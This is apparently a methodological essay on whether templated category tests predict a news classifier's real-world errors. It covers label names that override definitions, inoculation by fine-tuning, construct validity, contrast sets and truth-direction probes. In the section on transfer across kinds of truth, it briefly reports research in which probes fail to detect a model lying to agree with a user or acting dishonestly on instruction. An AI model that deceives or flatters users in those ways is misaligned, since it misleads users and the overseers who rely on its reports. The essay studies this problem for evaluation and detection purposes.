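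Unstated rules therefore cause some errors, but writing them out recovered much less than the 14.4 points that the improved questions gained overall. The benefit was also uneven. On EZ-STANCE, a dataset about the positions people take in tweets, adding the rules raised the score by 8.6 and 8.9 points for two sets of questions but by only 1.2 for a third. The rules may matter less than the count of 18 suggests, the sentences may have described them poorly, or Jev may not have followed the sentences.

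### Names that override their definitions

There is good evidence that typed decision models can ignore a written definition when the label's name suggests a different meaning. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with two options, each with a name and a definition. They then swapped the definitions, so that "yes" might mean "No human attention is warranted". A model that follows the definitions would still choose the same definition, even though it now has the other name.

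Jev chose a different definition 32.5% of the time when the names were "yes" and "no", compared with 2.1% when they were "0" and "1". For Laya, an open model of the same type, the figures were 76.9% and 6.5%. Asking Jev the same question twice changed at most 1.3% of its answers.

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* measures how much names and definitions each contribute. It includes one sentiment task and two entailment tasks, so the results bear directly on statement pairs. One version of Laya scored as follows:

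| Information about the options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| names and definitions | 84.9% |
| names only | 85.6% |
| definitions only, with letters as names | 79.7% |
| definitions attached to the wrong names | 13.6% |

The model could use the definitions, but it mostly relied on the names when it had both. The paper traces this to one expression in Laya's code, which puts each option's name in front of its definition in the model's input. A similar model, VON, receives only the definition. The researchers changed both models' inputs without retraining either model. When they removed the names from Laya's input, swapping them no longer had any effect. When they added the names to VON's input, its accuracy with mismatched names fell from 85.1% to 22.8%.

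This could affect any test that defines entailment strictly. Even if the option "entailment" includes the definition "the second statement must be true whenever the first is", the model might still use a looser sense of the word that it has learned. Its answers would then look like errors about chemists or charities.

The paper recommends asking a question twice with different names and the same definitions. If the probabilities change, the names are affecting the answer. This requires no correct labels, so it also works on a hosted model. Neutral names such as letters are not always better, because an ordinary name carries useful information when its usual meaning is the intended one. On a set of routing questions where only the definitions stated the rule, switching to letters raised Laya's accuracy by 15 points. On questions with three to sixteen options, Sun and colleagues found that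 letters lowered it from 56.4% to 27.8%.

A classifier trained on labelled examples can also fail because the test's labels differ from those in its training data. If that data labelled governments as places, the classifier may have learned the rule perfectly, but a test author who expects "organisation" will mark it wrong. The author should read the annotation guidelines before choosing the test's labels, because rewording the statements won't fix this error.

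### Inoculation by fine-tuning

If a tester can train the classifier further, there is a more direct way to look for the cause of a failure. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed giving the model a small dose of the test and seeing how it adapts. For a news classifier and a category test, the procedure would be:

1. Measure the classifier on its original news test and on the category test.
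2. Set aside a few of the category statements for training and keep the rest for testing.
3. Continue training the classifier on the few examples. Stop when its score on a separate sample of news has not improved for five passes through the examples.
4. Measure it on both tests again, and repeat with smaller and larger numbers of examples.

Suppose that the classifier starts with 95% on news and 60% on category statements. These invented scores illustrate the three possible outcomes:

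| News afterwards | Category statements afterwards | Liu and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | the original training data lacked examples of this kind |
| 95% | 61% | the model has a weakness that a little training doesn't fix |
| 80% | 93% | the test conflicts with the original data in some way |

In the third outcome, the important result is the drop on news, whether or not the category score improves. The two datasets might use different labelling rules, for instance, or one might contain surface cues that the other lacks.

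Liu and colleagues took two neural networks from before BERT, both trained on MultiNLI, and trained them further on altered pairs. One set of pairs had "and false is not true" at the end of each hypothesis, which adds a negation without changing the meaning. Another had "and true is true". On both sets, 100 examples, or less than 0.03% of the amount of original training data, were enough for one of the networks to close more than 90% of the gap between its score on the altered pairs and its original score. Further training hardly helped either network with spelling mistakes.

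A test of reasoning about numbers had the third outcome. One network closed the whole gap with 100 examples and the other with 750, but both got worse on the original pairs. Neither is likely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules correctly labeled more than 80% of the pairs. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral.

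A network can pass the negation test just by learning to ignore the phrase "and false is not true". Passing therefore shows that the network can overcome this distraction, but not that it can tell "Velmar is a person" from "Velmar is not a person".

Later work ran into the same difficulty. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) trained RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples of NLI about tables and found that its scores rose on the altered examples but fell on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the possibility that this kind of training overfits a model to artifacts in the new examples.

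### Did the training teach the distinction?

Even without surface cues, a good score after inoculation has two possible explanations. The classifier may have already learned that chemists are people and needed a few examples to adapt to the sentence form, or it may have learned that chemists are people from those examples. The second is possible in the six-category test, where 100 training examples could include every category pair about three times.

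The tester should keep the test's names and categories out of the training examples, as when training a new layer. For example, the training statements might be about doctors, banks and rivers, and the test statements about chemists, charities and islands. This control isn't perfect, because the classifier could still learn that doctors are people and extend this to chemists because the words are similar.

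If the news classifier needs far fewer examples than the original pretrained encoder to reach the same score, its training on news probably helped.

The training examples should also have a balanced mix of labels. Liu and colleagues point out that if nearly all the examples have the same label, the model will just learn to give that label.

None of this is possible with a hosted model that outsiders cannot train. The nearest substitute is to put worked examples in the prompt, as Madaan and colleagues did. Those examples can also reveal the answer, so they should use different categories from the test.

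A failure after inoculation is often easier to interpret than a success. If the classifier has learned the training statements about doctors and banks but still makes mistakes when the same sentences are about chemists and charities, unfamiliar wording is no longer a good explanation.

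## Do the results predict what a classifier does with ordinary text?

Suppose a news classifier passes a well-made category test. It labels the invented name Velmar a person in "Velmar is a chemist" and an organisation in "Velmar is a charity", whatever the template, and no surface cue helps it. This result doesn't establish that it will label chemists and charities correctly in next month's news, where sentences are longer, the names are real, and the text often doesn't state the category.

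Whether the test supports such a claim depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting them gave evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

The review describes several kinds of validity evidence. A category test needs at least these:

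| Requirement | Usual name | What it means for the news classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The items cover the property | content validity | the statements include the kinds of people, organisations and places found in news |
| The score agrees with other measures of the property, and only with those | convergent and discriminant validity | the score agrees with results on edited news sentences, and skill with "not" doesn't explain it |
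| The score predicts behaviour in real use | predictive validity | the classifier makes more errors in news about the categories it fails |

People can read a news sentence and decide whether a name refers to a person, so a tester can count the classifier's real errors and compare them with its results on the category test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out this kind of check because properties such as situational awareness have no gold-standard measure.

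### Covering the category

News stories mention footballers, ministers, defendants and singers with stage names, so a test whose only people are chemists and parents covers a small part of that range. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this fault construct underrepresentation. It calls the opposite fault, where something other than the property being tested affects the score, construct-irrelevant variance. This second fault occurs, for example, when a classifier fails a category statement because it mishandles "not".

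Strict labels make good coverage harder, because a test writer who wants every label to be certain will choose clear cases, which tend to be easy. Bean and colleagues describe a similar problem with mathematics questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so the scores wouldn't predict performance on larger numbers. To avoid favoring easy cases, the writer of a category test could randomly sample names from the news that the classifier will process, write down the narrowest category for each, and build the test from that list.

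Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) took more care over coverage than most researchers in *HateCheck*, which tests classifiers that detect hate speech. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees had seen moderation systems flag people who were quoting hateful posts to criticise them, so the researchers added tests for this. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. This is the same trade-off between covering more kinds of text and being certain that the labels are right.

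The result was 3,728 short texts, most of them made from templates with a slot for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people. Every non-hateful text closely resembles a hateful one. The researchers tested two BERT models, each trained on a different set of tweets, and two commercial systems. These are the accuracies for the BERT models and for Perspective, a system from Google's Jigsaw unit:

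| Type of text | Correct label | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hate with swearing | hateful | 82.9% | 72.9% | 100.0% |
| a hateful statement negated, as in "No [group] deserves to die" | not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| criticism that quotes hate | not hateful | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| a neutral mention of a group | not hateful | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% |

On ordinary held-out tweets, both BERT models had a macro F1 of about 70. That score did not reflect that they called nearly nine in ten negated statements hateful, or that accuracy differed greatly between groups. On templates that differed only in the group's name, the first BERT model was right 34.9% of the time for women and between 69% and 74% for each of the other groups.

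HateCheck is the closest parallel to a category test in form because it gives short templated statements to classifiers trained on ordinary text. The classifiers it tested are old, but the design would suit a current one. However, Röttger and colleagues did not measure whether the models that failed on negated statements also flagged real posts of that kind. The interviews make such errors plausible for real posts that quote hate to criticize it. The researchers also warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one weakness, and they recommend using the tests alongside held-out real data. Test coverage also has to be justified separately for each language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, dropped the tests of harmless words that look like slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent.

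A high failure rate on a template may still have little effect on ordinary accuracy. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) describes a classifier that was over 92% accurate on standard benchmarks but failed on 3,731 of 4,814 sentences from one template, or 78%. If sentences like these made up 1% of real text, the fault would cost less than one percentage point of accuracy. More generally, if wₖ is the share of real text that resembles pattern k, and fₖ is the failure rate on that pattern, then:

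expected error rate = Σₖ wₖfₖ

A tester can estimate fₖ from a template but has to count wₖ in real text. The formula also assumes that the failure rate on the template holds for real sentences of the same kind.

### Agreement between tests

Two tests can agree with each other and still both predict behaviour poorly. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave language models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. The scores were related much as theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. But none predicted the models' behaviour in practical tasks well. For sexism and racism, the correlation with behaviour was negative, so models with lower prejudice scores tended to behave worse.

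A category test measures a model's performance on a task rather than its statements about its attitudes, so it should be less prone to this failure. The warning about agreement still applies, because two sets of templated statements may agree only because both consist of four-word definitions, and a classifier that handles such definitions badly will fail both. Agreement between a templated test and a test made from real sentences would be stronger evidence.

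The tester can measure the other skills separately, as Bean and colleagues recommend, to find out whether they explain the score. For example, a tester who uses negated statements could first check how the classifier handles "not" with categories it is known to distinguish. If classifiers rank the same way on that check as on the full category test, the category test may mostly measure how well they handle negation.

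### Comparisons with realistic tasks

No published study appears to have compared scores on a templated test of entity categories with errors on natural text. The closest comparisons are about other subjects, and their results conflict.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared short tests of gender bias with longer writing tasks in *Bias in Language Models*. One short test gives a model the words "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. In the longer tasks, seven language models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for English learners, all about people in various occupations. The short tests did not predict bias in the longer texts. The model that was least biased on a short test was also least biased on the longer tasks no more often than expected by chance.

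The longer tasks were largely uncorrelated with each other as well, so part of the problem may be that bias isn't one stable property of a model. Seven models are also too few to detect a moderate correlation, since it would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

*MIRA* (2026), which measures how much useful information language models leave out when they answer medical questions, found much better agreement between results on artificial and real questions. For five models in two languages, the rank correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 on four measures. With only ten points, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.93, and the points aren't independent because each model appears twice. Still, the study shows that artificial items can preserve the order of models.

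One likely reason the results differ is that MIRA's artificial and real questions require the same kind of answer, while completing "accountant is" has little in common with writing a story. A category test can resemble either case. The task is the same as in news if the tester enters "Velmar is a chemist" into the news classifier and reads off its label for the name, but it is different if the tester trains a new layer to output entailment or contradiction.

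Aarab's comparison of zero-shot classifiers is the closest evidence about entailment itself, though none of its datasets concerns entities. For NLI models, the relationship between NLI scores and classification scores was almost linear. It was weaker for rerankers, some of which classified well despite moderate NLI scores. Embedding models, which classify by comparing the vectors of a text and a label, had nearly equal NLI scores but very different classification scores. A developer choosing between two embedding models would therefore learn little from their scores on statement pairs.

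All these studies compare models with each other, which can help a developer choose a classifier. They don't show whether the test items a classifier fails predict its errors on ordinary text, because that would require test items matched with ordinary text.

### Templates and natural rewrites

*CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on counting problems, such as how many ways five books can be arranged under certain conditions. A program generates each problem from a formal description and puts it into words with templates, which gives stilted text with names like "set_0" and "e_4". The researchers also produced natural-language rewrites, verified with a solver that the underlying problems had not changed, and tested four models on 300 matched pairs.

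Their results for each version and for both together also give the chance of solving the rewrite, depending on whether the model had solved the template:

| Model | Template right | Rewrite right | Both right | Rewrite right, if template right | Rewrite right, if template wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4% | 79.6% | 72.5% | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3% | 80.3% | 74.2% | 90% | 34% |
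| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 89.3% | 84.3% | 97% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.6% | 94.6% | 91.8% | 99% | 37% |

Each model's score on the templated problems was within about two percentage points of its score on the naturally worded ones, so the stilted wording hardly affected the averages. A model that solved a problem in the template usually also solved it in natural wording. Wrong answers were a poorer guide, since the models solved more than a third of the problems they had missed in the template when these were worded naturally. For GPT-5.5, this share is based on only about 22 problems.

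Some of the failures came from the templates' wording. Zhou and colleagues read 208 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers from the wider benchmark and found cases where the model had misread a condition. It took a rule that certain items must not all stand together to mean that no two of them may be neighbours, then counted correctly under that misreading.

This is encouraging for templated tests in general, with two reservations. First, the rewrites came from the same formal problems as the templates, so unlike a news story, they contain everything needed for the answer and little else. Second, all four are large language models, and a small encoder trained only on news is likely to lose more accuracy on unfamiliar sentence forms.

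### Small edits to real examples

A contrast set starts from real test examples instead of templates. The tester makes a small edit to each example, usually one that changes the correct label, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes too. This keeps the text ordinary while letting the tester control what differs between the original and edited versions. A team led by Matt Gardner set out the method in 2020.

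Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, built contrast sets for Moral Stories, a dataset of short stories in which someone acts morally or immorally. A RoBERTa model trained on these stories labelled 99.55% of the original test examples correctly. On all the edited stories together it scored 83.7%, but this average combines very different results:

| Edit | Should the label change? | Stories | Accuracy |
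|---|---|---|---|
| swap names or genders | no | 324 | 100% |
| replace the social norm stated with the story | no | 333 | 98.2% |
| add wording that hints at the wrong answer | no | 328 | 71.7% |
| change a detail of what happens | yes | 188 | 51.6% |

In one edit of the last kind, a child gives classmates candy cigarettes instead of cigarettes. The model would have scored about 50% on these stories by guessing. It had been right on nearly all the originals, so most of its errors must be cases where it kept its old answer when the right answer had changed. A model that ignored every edit would also get the perfect score on swapped names.

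The 51.6% figure is less certain than the gap between it and 99.55% suggests. With 188 stories, its 95% confidence interval is about ±7 percentage points. One person wrote the edits and decided the new labels, and moral labels are easier to dispute than entity categories. Fitzgerald acknowledges that a dataset's creators are best placed to write its contrast set.

The method is easy to apply to the news classifier. In "Marie Curie, who opened the laboratory in Leeds, declined to comment", the name refers to a person. Changing "who" to "which" makes it refer to an organisation, and the sentence still reads like news. A classifier that labels both versions "person" has failed to use the only word that shows what the name refers to. A contrast set of such sentences is a useful step between bare statements and unedited news, because it keeps the controlled difference of the statements but is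 worded like news.

### Activation probes for truth

The best-documented attempts to extend results from simple statements to other text come from research on activation probes. Researchers train a probe to distinguish a language model's activations for true statements from those for false ones. If the probe finds a direction in the activations that represents truth, it should also work on other kinds of statements. One common training set has statements about which class an animal belongs to, so it tests categories but not named entities.

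Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including animal classes, and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They tested eight Llama models:

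| Model | Topics on which the probes passed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a pass, which is a low bar, but the pattern still suggests that more capable models represent truth in a way that depends less on the wording. The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its activations for the animal statements. AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes had relied on something the model learned in training. Like the control tasks for new layers, this check guards against crediting a model with what the probe learned by itself.

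Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the language models, not to the probes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi later showed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026) that the choice of layer also matters. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers generalised well.

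An AUROC near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5 because it shows that the probe found a consistent but wrong pattern. In the early layers, it had probably learned to detect whether the city and country belong together. Checking for that gives the right answer for "Paris is in France" but the wrong one for "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Australia". A probe trained on "A robin is a bird" could likewise detect that the two words are related, and its perfect score on new animals would not reveal this.

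Poulis and colleagues also found that around layer 12, the direction that reverses under negation and the one that doesn't were about equally strong. Bao and colleagues had used layers 12 and 13 for the 8B models, so some of their failures may come from testing layers where the model had only partly separated truth from wording.

A classifier that passes the negation test may still do worse on harder text. Poulis and colleagues found that generalisation weakened when a statement required several steps, such as counting how many of five listed cities are in Germany, even though the facts were of the same kind. Bao and colleagues conclude that their probes transfer effectively to question answering, but Poulis and colleagues read the same results as showing weaker transfer to question answering than to logical variations of the statements.

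### Transfer across kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more widely, using statements that are true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or ethically. The definitional ones, such as "A triangle has three sides", are the closest to category statements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any of the five kinds worked well on the other four.

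The probes almost completely failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on each. In one, the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, which shows that a shared direction exists. But that probe had seen examples of these two kinds, so its success doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them from simple statements.

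The shared direction may also have little influence on the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues shifted the model's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers. Shifting them along the shared direction made it slightly less confident.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found less transfer when probes judged a model's own answers to questions from seven datasets. They transferred between three datasets of general factual questions, but not to biology or mathematics. Training on all the datasets except the target didn't close the gap.

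These results measure information in activations, while a category test usually measures answers, so none of the figures apply directly to the news classifier. But there is still a risk that a near-perfect score on simple statements depends on a pattern that fails, or even reverses, in other text. The researchers could not have detected this problem from the original score alone.

### A design for the news classifier

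To find out whether a category test predicts errors in news, a tester could compare categories within one classifier:

1. Choose 60 narrow categories, such as chemist, footballer, charity, bank, island and port, from a sample of the news that the classifier will process. Include some that are rare in its training data.
2. Put statements about invented members of each category to the classifier, in several templates. Record which categories it fails, by a rule fixed in advance.
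3. Collect 50 news sentences for each category, all published after the classifier's training data. Have people label the names by the guidelines behind that data, without knowing which categories failed.
4. Ask the same people to mark sentences with an obvious clue to the label, such as "aged 54".
5. Edit some of the sentences so that the name's category changes, and have other people check the new labels.
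6. Compare the classifier's error rates for the failed and passed categories, in the untouched sentences and in the edited ones.

Suppose that the classifier fails 15 categories and passes 45, and that its error rates on untouched news are 12% for the failed ones and 4% for the passed ones. The difference is 8 percentage points. Let F and P stand for the failed and passed groups, K for the number of categories in a group, e for the group's error rate, m for the number of sentences per category, and τ for the spread (standard deviation) of true error rates between categories in the same group. Then:

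SE = √[ (τ² + e_F(1 − e_F)/m) / K_F + (τ² + e_P(1 − e_P)/m) / K_P ]

If τ is 5 points, the 95% interval for the difference is about 8 ± 4 points, so the test would have predicted real errors. With only six categories, of which two failed and four passed, the same 3,000 sentences would give an interval of about 8 ± 9 points, and even that is too narrow for so few categories. The six categories in the running example are therefore too few to show whether the test predicts errors, however many news sentences the tester collects.

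A difference could also arise because rare categories are hard in both the test statements and ordinary text. The tester should compare failed and passed categories that are about equally common in the training data. If the difference disappears, counting training examples would have predicted the errors just as well, with less work.

The edited sentences help explain the result:

| Extra errors in edited news for failed categories | Extra errors in untouched news for failed categories | Likely explanation |
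|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the test detects a missing distinction that matters in news |
| yes | no | the distinction is missing, but news usually contains other clues |
| no | yes | something else, such as unusual names, makes these categories hard in news |
| no | no | the classifier has trouble with short definitions, not with the categories |

The tester can use the sentences marked in step 4 to check the second explanation. If clues in the text make up for a missing distinction, the classifier should still make extra errors on the failed categories in untouched sentences that lack an obvious clue. There may be few of these, so the tester might have to collect more. The tester can then reuse the labelled sentences for other news classifiers with the same labelling rules, if the sentences are also newer than those classifiers' training data.
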